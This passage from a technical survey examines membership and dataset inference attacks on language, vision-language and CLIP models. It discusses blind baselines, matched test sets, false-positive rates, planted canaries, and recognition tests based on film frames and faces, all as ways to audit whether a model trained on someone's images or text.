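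In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) repeated the test on four of these subsets and got the right answer in 28 of 32 cases. The test did less well on seven medical language models, where it never detected the training questions from the exam benchmark MedQA.

The method requires the model's loss on text that the writer supplies, and the leading APIs do not return this loss. Maini and colleagues suggest that a court or another trusted third party could get access to it in a dispute. The method also requires a validation set that resembles the suspect set and that the company cannot have seen.

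*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) tries to remove the second requirement by generating the validation set with a small model trained on some of the owner's documents. Synthetic text differs from real text regardless of membership, so one classifier first measures how well the wording alone separates the two sets. The test then checks whether a second classifier, which also uses the membership scores, separates them better.

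This correction works only if the synthetic text closely resembles the real text. Zarzecki and colleagues found that with 2,000 documents per set, wording alone separated real from synthetic text with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, and the test was right in 12 of 32 cases. It was right in 23 of 32 with the synthetic text from the original study, whose generator had trained on far more documents. Few photographers or writers have enough material to train such a generator.

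### Dataset inference from text alone

Two newer methods do without token probabilities, although their published tests cover only text models.

In *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) take five open models that were not trained on the dataset and fine-tune a copy of each on it. They keep only the questions for which fine-tuning moved every model's answer much closer to the dataset's answer. They then put those questions to the suspect model and check whether its answers are more like those of the fine-tuned copies or the originals. Most items barely change a model's answers, so without this selection the method classified every model as not trained on the dataset.

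The method correctly classified all 40 models tested on each of four instruction-tuning datasets. In a harder test, it wrongly identified 5 out of 100 models as trained on the owner's data when they had trained on the other half of the same dataset. An owner of image-and-question data could try the same approach with open vision-language models. It is less suited to pretraining data because it depends on fine-tuning visibly changing the model's answers.

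In *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) present CatShift, a method that fine-tunes the suspect model on part of a dataset through the provider's API. It then compares the model's continuations of the remaining texts before and after fine-tuning. If they change more than they do for a dataset the model is known not to have seen, this counts as evidence of membership. Xiong and colleagues argue that repeating old training data shifts the model's outputs more because they are unusually sensitive to small parameter changes around that data.

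CatShift had an AUC of 0.979 on one small Pythia model. On GPT-3.5, it gave a p-value of 0.00006 for books that the researchers count as training data and 0.711 for books that they do not. The GPT-3.5 test cost about $156. An outsider cannot use CatShift on models that lack a fine-tuning service, such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Sets that a developer used only in part

Pooling works best when the developer used either the whole set or none of it. If the developer trained on only a fraction $f$ of the images, the average score rises by $f\delta$ instead of $\delta$, and the attacker needs about $1/f^2$ times as many images for the same AUC. That is four times as many if the developer used half the set, and a hundred times as many if it used a tenth.

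Hu and colleagues argue that developers usually collect everything they can reach, so equally accessible items tend to enter the training data together. In their experiments, the success rate stayed above 0.8 as long as less than 20% of a set had the opposite membership status from the rest. Zhou and colleagues' method failed when the developer had trained on less than half of the dataset. A developer who sampled a website at random or dropped small and poorly captioned pictures could easily train on less than half of a photographer's portfolio.

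A positive result is also evidence only that the developer used some of the photographs in the collection. It does not identify which ones, and a copyright claim over one picture may depend on that.

### Differences that have nothing to do with training

Pooling makes any consistent difference between the suspected images and the comparison images easier to detect, whatever its cause. Suppose that training had no effect, but the suspected images score a tenth of a standard deviation higher because their subjects are slightly plainer. The AUC would be 0.53 for one image, which is close to chance, 0.76 for sets of 100, and 0.99 for sets of 1,000. An attacker who pooled more images would therefore become more confident in the false conclusion that the model was trained on them.

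Zarzecki and colleagues found errors of this kind when they applied Maini's test to OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They used each benchmark's training questions as the suspect set and its test questions as the unseen set. The test wrongly identified the training questions of MMLU and DROP, two widely used benchmarks, as part of OLMo 2's training data at all three model sizes, probably because a benchmark's training and test questions differ slightly in difficulty or style. Across all their experiments with three detection methods, 201 of 335 results were correct.

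A good comparison set is hard to find even for someone who owns the material. Maini and colleagues suggest unpublished drafts, and a photographer could use unpublished pictures from the same shoots. But she presumably published the sharper pictures with clearer subjects, and a model may describe those better without having trained on them. She can partly check for this by running the same comparison on an open model released before she published any of the pictures. If the published ones score higher there too, the difference does not come from training.

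## Whether reported successes detect training membership

To measure how well an attack works on a closed model, researchers need images that the model trained on and comparable images that it did not. These are hard to find because only the company knows which images the model trained on.

*EncoderMI* (2021) faced this problem when it tested an attack on CLIP's image encoder. OpenAI had not released CLIP's training data, so the researchers collected "potential members" and compared them with images they treated as certain non-members. The studies of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini described earlier also had to assume that older public images were members.

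The non-members in those studies were newer photographs or generated images, so an attack could get a high AUC by recognizing how they differed from the members. Ko and colleagues, who took their non-members from other datasets, argued that this matches a real attack, in which the developer trains on one web collection and the attacker scrapes another. But a real attacker also has to judge images that resemble the training data and were never in it, and such a test contains few of those images.

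### Classifiers that never query the model

One check is to train a classifier on the images alone, without access to the target model. If this "blind" classifier can separate members from non-members, the two groups differ visibly, and an attack could exploit the same difference. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) applied this check to text test sets and concluded that current evaluations on large general-purpose models "cannot be trusted".

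In *OpenLVLM-MIA*, Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a classifier could tell members from non-members in the two VL-MIA image sets using only the images. They turned each image into a vector with DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, then trained a linear classifier on four-fifths of the vectors at a time and tested it on the rest. On the Flickr set, the classifier had an AUC of 0.949 and identified 81.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. On the DALL-E set, the figures were 0.729 and 24.0%.

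Two other groups built blind classifiers that did even better. The table compares them with published attacks on LLaVA-1.5.

| Method | Queries the target? | AUC, Flickr set | AUC, DALL-E set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of objects in the image (*Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*) | No | 0.820 | 0.532 |
| DINOv2 vectors (Miyamoto and colleagues) | No | 0.949 | 0.729 |
| Small image network trained on 300 images (*Revisiting Data Auditing*) | No | 0.991 | 0.874 |
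| Ten measures of texture (*Revisiting Data Auditing*) | No | Not reported | 0.996 |
| Hand-designed image features (Emelyanov and colleagues) | No | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| ICIMIA, comparing image vectors | Yes | 0.881 | Did not work |
| CSA-MIA | Yes | 0.821 | Not tested |
| MaxRényi-K%, best result in Wu and colleagues' run | Yes | 0.743 | Not tested |
| DistractMIA | Yes | 0.671 | 0.582 |
| ICIMIA, comparing descriptions | Yes | 0.652 | Did not work |
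| KCMP | Yes | 0.598 | 0.565 |

Every attack in the table scores well below the best blind classifier. Emelyanov and colleagues cite a published attack result of 0.942 on the Flickr set, but that figure matches KCMP's result for sets of 30 images, so it cannot be compared with the single-image scores.

*Revisiting Data Auditing* also examines how members and non-members differ. The Flickr members date from before 2014, at least a decade before the non-members. They show more wildlife and natural scenes, while the non-members show more man-made objects. In the DALL-E set, the subjects match, so counting objects barely helps to tell the groups apart. The generated images differ from the others in fine texture, which people may not notice.

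Comparing an attack with a weak blind classifier can make the attack look better than it is. On the DALL-E set, texture measures reach an AUC of 0.996, so differences between the pictures could easily account for the 0.815 that GPT-4 reaches in the study by Li and colleagues. Compared only with the 0.729 from DINOv2 vectors, GPT-4's score could look like evidence of memorization.

### What the blind scores prove

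The blind classifier's AUC of 0.949 doesn't prove that the attacks rely on the age or subject of the photographs, because the classifier learned from labelled examples, which most of the attacks don't use. An attack with an AUC of 0.8 might be detecting training membership, differences between the photographs, or both.

The Flickr test cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a high score on it is not evidence for or against the model having memorized its training images. LLaVA's developers trained it on COCO photographs, and this may account for part of the attacks' scores.

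*Revisiting Data Auditing* tested more directly whether the attacks respond to differences between pictures. It paired the new Flickr photographs with the DALL-E images, none of which the models had trained on, and ran the attacks as if one group were members. On LLaVA-1.5, MaxRényi-K% separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.799 using the instruction's probabilities and 0.669 using the description's. Its AUCs on the real Flickr test in the same study were lower, at 0.666 and 0.574.

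The attack can therefore achieve a fairly high AUC even when none of the images were in the training data. The comparison probably overstates the effect on the real test, because a photograph differs more from a generated image than from another photograph.

Differences between pictures can also reverse a score. On LLaVA-OneVision, a newer open model, the perplexity of the description had an AUC of 0.145 on the Flickr set. A model that had memorized the old photographs should have given their descriptions lower perplexity, so memorization cannot explain this result. The GPT-4 scores below 0.5 described earlier may have the same cause.

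### A test with matched images and known members

Miyamoto and colleagues built a test without these problems, or at least with much smaller ones. They trained their own model on public data, following LLaVA's design, so they could check which images it had seen. Training had three stages:

1. The vision encoder trained on about 2.32 billion image-text pairs from LAION, a public web collection.
2. The projector trained on 558,000 pairs.
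3. Instruction tuning used 665,000 conversations.

The test set had 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members for each stage, 6,000 images in all. The non-members for the first two stages came from COYO, another web collection of about the same age. Those for instruction tuning came from a validation split that the model had not trained on.

The researchers tested ten probability-based scores: perplexity, three versions of Min-K% and six of MaxRényi-K%. They computed the scores separately for the image, instruction and description positions, and then for the instruction and description positions together.

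| Training stage | Blind classifier's AUC | Range of the attacks' AUCs | Most members caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 0.554 | 0.450 to 0.526 | 7.8% |
| Projector | 0.583 | 0.407 to 0.513 | 7.5% |
| Instruction tuning | 0.515 | 0.484 to 0.527 | 6.8% |

An attacker on a closed API would have only the description's probabilities, which gave AUCs between 0.475 and 0.527. With 2,000 images, the standard error of an AUC is about 0.013, so the highest score is only about two standard errors above chance (0.5), and it is the best of more than a hundred results.

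The lowest of these scores, an AUC of 0.407 at the projector stage, is seven standard errors below chance, and reversing the rule would give 0.593. Miyamoto and colleagues describe all the scores as indistinguishable from guessing, which is not quite right for this one. The blind classifier also found the largest remaining difference between the groups at the projector stage, and the attack was probably detecting that difference.

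### How far the result goes

The study tests only one model, which has 7 billion parameters, and does not test text-only attacks. A larger model, or one trained more times on the same images, might memorize more.

The non-members may also include images the model was trained on. Miyamoto and colleagues removed duplicates by comparing MD5 hashes, which match only when two files are identical byte for byte, so this check would miss resized or recompressed copies. Two web collections of the same age probably share many pictures in different sizes, and each shared picture labelled as a non-member would pull the AUC towards 0.5.

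Emelyanov and colleagues object to using a large pretrained network like DINOv2 for the blind check, and prefer hand-designed features. The VL-MIA sets still fail the check, since their own classifier separates the groups even more easily. But DINOv2 vectors did not capture most of the texture difference in the DALL-E set, so they may also have failed to capture a difference in the new sets of matched images.

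Other matched tests mostly agree, and one of them includes a text-only attack. *Revisiting Data Auditing* drew 300 members from COCO's training split and 300 non-members from its test split, and a blind classifier could not tell them apart. Across four open models, the probability-based AUCs were between 0.455 and 0.568. The text-only attack was the image-only method of Hu and colleagues, which measures how consistently a model describes a picture:

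| Model | AUC, VL-MIA Flickr set | AUC, matched COCO set |
|---|---|---|
| Cambrian-1 | 0.761 | 0.505 |
| Molmo | 0.668 | 0.533 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.216 | 0.517 |

There may still be a small signal. Of the 24 COCO results that used the description's probabilities, 23 were above 0.5. They all came from the same 600 images, though, so a slight difference between the two groups could have raised most of them. KCMP's matched test on DAM, described earlier, also found a weak signal in the text and a stronger one in the probabilities. Emelyanov and colleagues found little bias in LAION-MI, a test set for image generators. There, the best published attack identified 2.42% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 1.11% for their blind classifier.

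*Revisiting Data Auditing* also trained classifiers on the models' internal activations, which no API returns. Most of these classifiers had AUCs below 0.65 on the matched sets. One of the better results was an AUC of 0.650 for LLaVA-OneVision on COCO. The same COCO photographs appear in several parts of that model's training data, and the paper suggests that this repetition may have strengthened the signal.

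### Why more data weakens the signal

CLIP learns by moving the vectors of an image and its caption closer together, so the simplest attack measures the cosine similarity of the two vectors and classifies the pair as part of the training set if the similarity is high enough. In *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, Gomez (2026) studied how the membership signal changes with the size of the training set.

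Gomez trained three CLIP models with the same settings on 4 million, 40 million and 400 million pairs. Each model made 32 passes over its data. The members and non-members came from one shuffled pool and went through the same processing. As the training set grew, the attack's AUC fell from 0.941 to 0.625 to 0.511.

A short argument explains the decline. During one pass over $N$ pairs, each pair supplies about $1/N$ of the total update to the model. After $T$ passes, its own contribution is at most proportional to $T/N$. The similarity between two vectors can change only as fast as the model's parameters do, so the average advantage $\Delta$ of a member over a non-member has the same limit:

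$$\Delta \leq C\,\frac{T}{N}$$

Here $C$ depends on the learning rate and the model's design. The proof simplifies how CLIP trains, but Gomez found that the measured gap did shrink almost exactly in proportion to $1/N$.

The AUCs fit the rule less closely. If the scores had the same spread in every model, a tenfold larger gap would have raised the AUC from 0.625 at 40 million pairs to about 0.999 at 4 million, but the measured value was 0.941. The scores were probably more spread out in the 4-million-pair model. From 40 million to 400 million pairs, the rule predicts a fall to 0.513, close to the measured 0.511.

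Commercial developers may use more data and make fewer passes over it. If the rule still held at that scale, a single pass over 400 million pairs would give an AUC of about 0.5003. The bound applies only to attacks that compare whole-image and caption vectors. It does not cover cases where a model memorizes a particular face or an unusual word.

Gomez also repeated Ko and colleagues' kind of test, with members from LAION and non-members from other datasets, and compared the results with the matched pool:

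| Method | AUC, different datasets | AUC, matched pool |
|---|---|---|
| Blind classifier that reads only the captions | 0.984 | 0.501 |
| Similarity threshold | 0.759 | 0.511 |
| Ko and colleagues' trained attack | 0.935 | 0.501 |
| Similarity averaged while randomly disabling parts of the model | 0.983 | 0.526 |
| Loss and gradient, using the model's weights | 0.888 | 0.535 |

Gomez regards only the last method as reliably better than chance on the matched pool. But the test used 27,000 members and 27,000 non-members, which gives a standard error of about 0.0025, so the scores of 0.511 and 0.526 probably reflect small real effects too. These effects are far too small to help determine whether a particular picture was in the training data.

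### Repetition, late training and type of data

In studies of text models, attacks also become less effective as the training set grows. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tested fine-tuned models, and its best attack fell from an AUC of 0.870 with 10,000 training texts to 0.724 with 250,000. Repeating the training data usually makes attacks more effective. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small text model on the same data for ten passes, the AUC of their attack rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

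Extra passes over the training data do not always help the attacker. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) followed one model through training and found that posts from Hacker News, a technology forum, became easier to detect at first, but then the AUC levelled off or fell. For a set of mathematics problems, the AUC fell as the number of passes rose.

Recent fine-tuning can leave a clear trace in vision-language models. *Revisiting Data Auditing* fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 for ten passes on charts and scanned documents, with members and non-members chosen at random. Scores based on the model's own descriptions reached AUCs of about 0.61 for charts and 0.65 for documents. When the attacker also had the exact training text, AUCs were 0.75 to 0.79 after only three passes. This stronger attack needs probabilities that a closed API would not return.

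The most thorough matched test so far, *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), covers text and uses OLMo 2, whose training data is public. It matched members and non-members on wording in every category, and on quality and date where possible. It excluded any non-member in which 20% or more of the 13-word sequences occurred in the training data. A blind classifier that counted words had an average AUC of 0.50, equivalent to chance.

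Of 18 attacks tested on models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, two tied for the best average, 0.68. One of them compares a text's loss with how well the text compresses. That average is clearly better than the results for images, but the attacker had the exact training text and the model's probabilities for it. Two attacks that work by prompting the model, and so come closest to what a closed API allows, averaged 0.49.

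The type of text mattered more than the training stage. Among the attacks that worked reasonably well, the average AUC was 0.86 on problems from curated mathematics datasets and 0.59 on everything else. Repetition does not explain the gap, because the AUC was 0.62 on a set of web text that appeared nine times in training and 0.74 on a mathematics set that appeared about 1.5 times on average.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues then removed the matching, which changed some AUCs by up to 0.42. On a set of mathematical web pages, the AUC for perplexity rose by 0.29, while the AUC for the compression-based score fell by 0.31. A mismatched test can therefore hide a real signal as well as create a false one, so researchers cannot correct an old result by subtracting a fixed amount for bias.

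### Why an accusation needs a known false-positive rate

Even if an attack worked on matched images, a photographer who wanted to accuse a company of training on her picture would still have to show that the attack rarely gives a positive result for a model that never trained on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that outsiders cannot show this for a large commercial model.

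They imagine that the developer collects a dataset $D$ containing the picture $x$, and then flips a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. The false-positive rate is the chance that a model $f$ trained without the picture still gets a score $T(f,x)$ in the range $S$ that counts as "member":

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D \setminus \{x\})}\left[\,T(f, x) \in S\,\right]$$

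Directly estimating the chance that an attack would wrongly flag a picture $x$ as training data requires training the model many times without $x$, which is as impractical for an outsider as training shadow models. Researchers therefore usually run the attack on other pictures that the model cannot have seen and count how many it wrongly flags. This measures the error rate across those pictures, which may differ from the chance of error for $x$.

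Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose a model trained without an item $x$ has a loss of 0 on it half the time, by chance, and a loss of 1 otherwise, while every other unseen item always has a loss of 1. A test that treats low loss as evidence of membership will never wrongly classify the other unseen items as members, but it will wrongly classify $x$ as a member half the time.

The comparison items are also a problem because newer pictures differ from older ones. Pictures from just before and just after a model's training cutoff are more alike, but the official cutoff date may be wrong, and the developer may have scraped the source website years before the cutoff. OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include material from after the official cutoff.

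Comparing a published work with unpublished material can mislead, because a model may have learned about the published work from other sources. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with *Harry Potter*. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it would have trained on reviews and encyclopedia articles about him. Similarly, a model could learn from copies, descriptions and imitations of a well-known photograph without training on the original file. Comparing the photograph with an unpublished picture from the same shoot would not remove this effect.

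Near-copies matter even for pictures that are not famous. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often label a non-member as a member when it closely resembles one. They describe an auditor who presents such an attack in court and a defendant who responds by showing how often it is wrong on similar items. An attack might correctly establish that a model trained on some pictures of a building without establishing whose pictures they were.

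*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can be added to an existing attack to limit the expected share of flagged pictures that were not in the training data. This is the right quantity to control, but the guarantee is estimated from known non-members. It holds only if the attack scores the untrained pictures among the suspects much as it scores those non-members, which an outsider testing a closed model usually cannot check.

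As Zhang and colleagues point out, matched tests on open models measure an attack's false-positive rate for those models and datasets, and provide little information about the rate on a commercial model.

### Planting a random item

There is a way to get a valid false-positive rate without retraining anything, but the owner has to prepare before the developer collects the data. Zhang and colleagues describe it for text. A news site makes a large set $\mathcal{X}$ of meaningless codes, picks one at random, and hides it in an article. After the model's release, the site ranks all the codes by how strongly the model appears to recognize them. If the published code is among the top $k$, the site concludes that the model trained on it. The false-positive rate is at most

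$$\text{FPR} \leq \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

If the model never trained on the published code, the random choice of which code to publish had no influence on the model. Each code was equally likely to be the published one, and only $k$ codes can occupy the top $k$ places. With 1,000 codes, the published one would therefore rank first by chance at most once in a thousand tries. This holds for any model and any score, including a text-only one. The code has to be meaningless so that nobody quotes it elsewhere.

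A photographer could do something similar by making 1,000 versions of a picture, each with a different small mark, and publishing one at random. The bound would control false accusations but would not make a weak attack stronger. If training raised a picture's score by 0.3 standard deviations, about the effect KCMP found on DAM, the published version would rank in the top 1% only about 2% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting training at a 1% false-positive rate would require about 110 such pictures, if their scores were independent.

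A mark in an image is harder to detect than a code in a text. A developer may shrink the picture enough to erase the mark. Even if the mark survives, an automatic caption would probably not mention it, so training might leave little trace of it. Putting the same random mark on every picture in a portfolio would give the model more chances to learn it.

Researchers have tested planted items that include images in models they trained themselves. *Curation Leaks* (2026) looked for planted fingerprints in CLIP models trained on selected image-text pairs. Models without fingerprints gave almost no signal, and in the others the signal grew with the number of passes over the data. These conditions favored detection because every model processed 10 million samples in total, so a model with only 100,000 training pairs processed each pair 100 times.

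Watermarks work on a similar principle. The owner of a text uses a random key to favor certain words, and later tests whether the model favors them too. According to Zhang and colleagues, this can work when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. They also accept extraction, covered in the next section, as evidence when a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage.

### Disclosure and inspection

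These preparations don't help with pictures that are already online. For those, the most direct evidence is the training data itself. If a developer published a searchable list of its training images, a photographer could look hers up without an inference attack. The list would have to support searches for similar pictures, because file hashes would miss resized copies. A summary naming only the source websites would be weaker evidence, because developers filter what they collect.

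A court could instead order the company to let an expert search the training data in private. The expert would need access to the data from every stage of training, including images that the company used for the model in question but has since deleted. Access to the model alone would be less useful. The expert would see the token probabilities that the API withholds, but would still not know how often the attack gives a positive result for models that were not trained on the picture.

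Disclosure could also allow better tests. Gomez set aside random blocks of data before training, so the non-members differed from the members only by chance. A commercial developer could do the same and give the held-out images to an auditor. The auditor could then measure how often an attack on the company's model wrongly flags images from that source as training data, although Zhang and colleagues' objection about any single picture would remain.

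## Attacks that make the model name or reproduce training content

The attacks described so far measure small differences between a model's answers about members and non-members. Another kind looks for an output so specific that the model could hardly have guessed it, such as a film's title or a page of a novel. One such output can be strong evidence of membership, and the attacker needs only the generated text.

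The strength of the evidence depends on how likely a model would be to produce the same output without having trained on the material. For text, that chance falls quickly with length. If the tokens' probabilities average 0.5 (as a geometric mean) for a model that never saw the text, the chance of producing a run of seven tokens, or about five words, is 1 in 128, while the chance for a run of 50 tokens is about one in $10^{15}$. Over 100 attempts, the chance of producing the seven-token run at least once rises to about 54%, but the 50-token run remains practically impossible.

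A failed extraction attempt is much weaker evidence than a successful one. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization, where the weights store a piece of training data in some form, from extraction, where the model outputs it. A model can memorize a text that nobody manages to extract, and it can train on a text without memorizing it.

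### Naming a film from a single frame

*DIS-CO* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether vision-language models can name a film from a single frame. The models must write the title themselves instead of choosing from a list. The test set has 14,000 frames from 100 films. Half of the films, mostly box-office hits, were released before 2023, and the other half came out after the models' training cutoffs, the latest of which was October 2023.

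Each film supplied 100 "main" frames, which usually show important characters, and 40 "neutral" frames of landscapes, objects or minor characters. A separate model captioned every frame under instructions not to reveal the film or its characters. Duarte and colleagues then asked the tested models to name the film from the caption alone. For a stricter count, they discarded every frame whose film the model could also name this way.

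The table gives the share of correct answers for the two closed models:

| Test | GPT-4o, older films | GPT-4o, new films | Gemini 1.5 Pro, older films | Gemini 1.5 Pro, new films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral frames | 33.8% | 0.2% | 20.9% | 0.4% |
| Neutral frames, stricter count | 22.6% | 0.2% | 15.2% | 0.4% |
| Captions of neutral frames | 12.8% | 0.1% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Neutral frames, four titles to choose from | 72.1% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 29.5% |
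| Main frames | 70.4% | 1.0% | 42.9% | 1.0% |

A correct title is better evidence that a film was in the training data when the model supplies it without options. GPT-4o picked the correct title out of four for about 41% of the neutral frames from films it could not have trained on, but it almost never named the film correctly when it had to supply the title itself.

Duarte and colleagues classified whole films by the share of frames that the model identified. On neutral frames, the AUC was 0.989 for GPT-4o and 0.942 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o's AUC was 1.000 on main frames, but it was also 1.000 on captions of those frames. Written descriptions were enough to separate the older films from the newer ones perfectly, so the AUC alone is not evidence that the model trained on a film's images. Better evidence is that GPT-4o identified many more frames from the picture than from the caption.

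Even that comparison is imperfect, because the captions leave out details a viewer would use to identify the film. A caption might describe a well-known actress only as a woman in a white dress. A model that recognized her in the frame could guess the film without having trained on any frame from it. This is less of a problem for the neutral frames, though some of them show minor characters.

The new films are also an unusually easy control, because GPT-4o had information about only 20 of the 50 when the researchers asked about them. It could hardly have named the other 30, even if it was good at guessing films from their style or cast. For sequels such as *Kung Fu Panda 4*, it may have named an earlier film in the series, which would count as a wrong answer.

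### Linking a face to a name

Identity inference applies the same idea to people. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, tested whether CLIP had trained on named photographs of a particular person. The attacker needs the person's name and some photographs, which do not have to be the ones in the training data. The test works as follows:

1. The attacker collects up to 30 photographs of the person and a list of 1,000 names that includes the real one.
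2. The attacker puts each name into 21 caption templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the name.
3. For each template, CLIP picks the best-matching name for every photograph, and the most frequent choice wins.
4. If the real name wins for at least one template, the attacker concludes that the person was in the training data.

In the controlled experiment, the researchers trained CLIP models on about 2.8 million image-text pairs. They added named photographs of 100 actors and left out another 100 actors from the same collection. With 75 photographs per person in the training data, the attack identified more than 95% of the included actors and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.8% of the others. It identified about two-thirds of the included actors with 10 photographs per person and about a quarter with one.

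Hintersdorf and colleagues also tested CLIP models trained on 400 million pairs from LAION. The attack identified at least 69% of the tested people who appeared in the dataset fewer than 300 times, and it produced no false positives. But the researchers could find only eight people who were not in the dataset, so the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level.

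One argument that false positives are extremely unlikely is that CLIP would have to pick the right name out of 1,000 for many photographs in a row. This treats the photographs as independent, but they all show the same face. If CLIP associates that face with some name for an irrelevant reason, it will probably pick that name for most of the photographs. In the worst case, each template amounts to a single random choice, and 21 templates give a false-positive rate of up to 2.1%. This is still low and close to the rate in the controlled experiment.

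The researchers did not test any closed chat models. Their method compares CLIP's vectors for faces and names, which a chat API does not return. An attacker could ask a chat model to name the person in a photograph, but providers often train their models to decline. GPT-4o, for example, answered "Unknown" in *MMPB* (2025) when asked whether a person from a labelled reference photograph appeared in another picture.

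### What recognition proves

A model can learn what a film looks like without training on a copy of it, because posters, trailers, reviews with stills and fan sites pair the film's images with its title. Zhang and colleagues' Harry Potter example, described earlier, raises the same problem for text.

For a studio that wants to show that a company trained on a copy of its film, the relevant comparison is therefore

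$$\frac{P(\text{recognition} \mid \text{film and publicity material})}{P(\text{recognition} \mid \text{publicity material only})}$$

The new films in DIS-CO don't measure the denominator of this fraction, because the models had no chance to train on those films and little or no chance to train on the stills and reviews that accumulate after a release.

A few new films are a better comparison because they reached cinemas within about three months of the latest cutoff, when some publicity was presumably already online. GPT-4o had information about *Trolls Band Together*, *Aquaman and the Lost Kingdom* and *Godzilla Minus One*, but identified only 0%, 2% and 6% of their frames. This suggests that early publicity is not enough to make a film's frames identifiable. It does not rule out that the model learned from the far larger amount of material about a film like *Frozen*, which it identified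 in nearly 90% of cases.

Duarte and colleagues tried to settle the matter by testing ten people, who identified 19.0% of neutral frames from films they had seen and 2.3% from films they had only heard of. GPT-4o's stricter score of 22.6% is close to the score of people who had seen the films. But people who have not seen a film have usually seen only its poster and perhaps a trailer, while a model trained on the web may have processed thousands of stills from it.

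Another experiment in the paper shows that a model can learn to identify a film without training on all of it. Qwen2-VL 7B, a small open model, was fine-tuned on frames from *IF*, a film released in 2024. It began to identify the film accurately after training on about 1,500 different frames, a quarter of those available. A popular film may well have that many stills online, although their labels would be less consistent. GPT-4o and Gemini also did better on films with higher box-office revenue. This fits training on either pirated copies or online stills, since popular films have more of both.

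DIS-CO is therefore good evidence that these models trained on images from many of the older films. It is much weaker evidence that the companies used the films themselves, and it cannot identify a particular file.

The objection matters less for identity inference. If a person asks whether a model was trained on named pictures of them, the answer is valid whichever website the pictures came from. But it doesn't tell a photographer whether the model was trained on their picture of that person, because the model may have learned the face from other people's photographs.

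Recognition attacks also need something distinctive for the model to name. Films, famous paintings and public figures have names that appear repeatedly beside their images. An ordinary photograph of a heron has no such name, and a model could correctly answer "heron" whether or not it had trained on that picture.

### Continuing a text from its opening

An attacker who has a text can give the model its opening and check how much of the rest the model reproduces. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, turned this into a membership score. The attacker samples several continuations and counts the words of the true ending that fall within a matching run of at least $L$ words:

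$$\text{coverage}_L = \frac{\text{words of the true ending inside a matching run of at least } L \text{ words}}{\text{words in the true ending}}$$

Suppose the true ending is "the heron stood in the reeds and waited for dawn", and the model writes "the heron stood in the water and waited for food". With $L = 3$, the matching runs are "the heron stood in the" and "and waited for", so the coverage is 8 out of 10 words. With $L = 4$, only the first run counts, and the coverage is 5 out of 10. The attacker can combine the scores in several ways, but taking the highest suits this attack because even one close reproduction is unlikely for a text the model has never seen.

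N-gram Coverage repeats the same request, whereas PETAL needs a separate request for each token. N-gram Coverage usually improves as the attacker collects more continuations. On Wikipedia passages, it reached an AUC of 0.64 on one version of GPT-3.5, compared with 0.55 for an earlier text-only attack. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that the score may partly reflect differences in subject and date, because the members were articles from before 2017 and the non-members were articles from after 2023.

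To reduce this problem, they built a harder set from two versions of the same articles, one from before 2017 and one from 2024 or later. They also tested newer closed models and found that GPT-4o was more resistant than older OpenAI models, which they interpret as a sign that privacy protection is improving.

There are other possible explanations. GPT-4o's training data extends to late 2023, so it probably included later versions of these Wikipedia articles. Those versions may resemble the 2024 text more than the pre-2017 text, which would lower the AUC. GPT-4o may also paraphrase more than GPT-3.5 does. In either case, the attack would find less evidence even if GPT-4o had trained on and memorized just as much of the text.

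### Quizzes and interviews

Two attacks from 2026 test whether the model knows facts from an item instead of looking for exact wording. *Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4 to turn each item into four multiple-choice questions, and the attacker classifies the item as a member if the target model gets at least two right. This threshold is lenient, because random guessing among four options per question would pass it 26% of the time. Some options are also easy to rule out, such as a viewer rating of 0 for a television series.

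The attack's average AUC was 0.873 across six models, and GPT-4o was the easiest target. But Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned each model, including GPT-4o, on the items that served as members. The results show that a model can answer questions about material it trained on recently, but they are weak evidence of whether the attack could detect a document in GPT-4o's original training data. The facts in the questions also matter more than the wording, so a model could pass the quiz after training on a different article about the same subject.

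*Have You Ever Seen Them?* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) tests whether a model was trained on information about a particular person or organization. The attacker gives the model a name, with a list of related names and terms as clues, and asks who or what the name refers to. The attacker then repeats the question with the clues reordered, removed or replaced, or at different temperatures. The answers should stay consistent if the model was trained on that information, and otherwise change each time because the model is making them up.

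On OpenLLaMA-7B, an open model with public training data, the best AUC was 0.970 for people and 0.892 for organizations. These figures probably overstate how well the attack detects training, since a model could give more consistent answers about members just because their clues fit together. The members had their real names and clues from a single Wikipedia page. The researchers made the non-members by joining half of one real name to half of another and taking the clues from unrelated pages.

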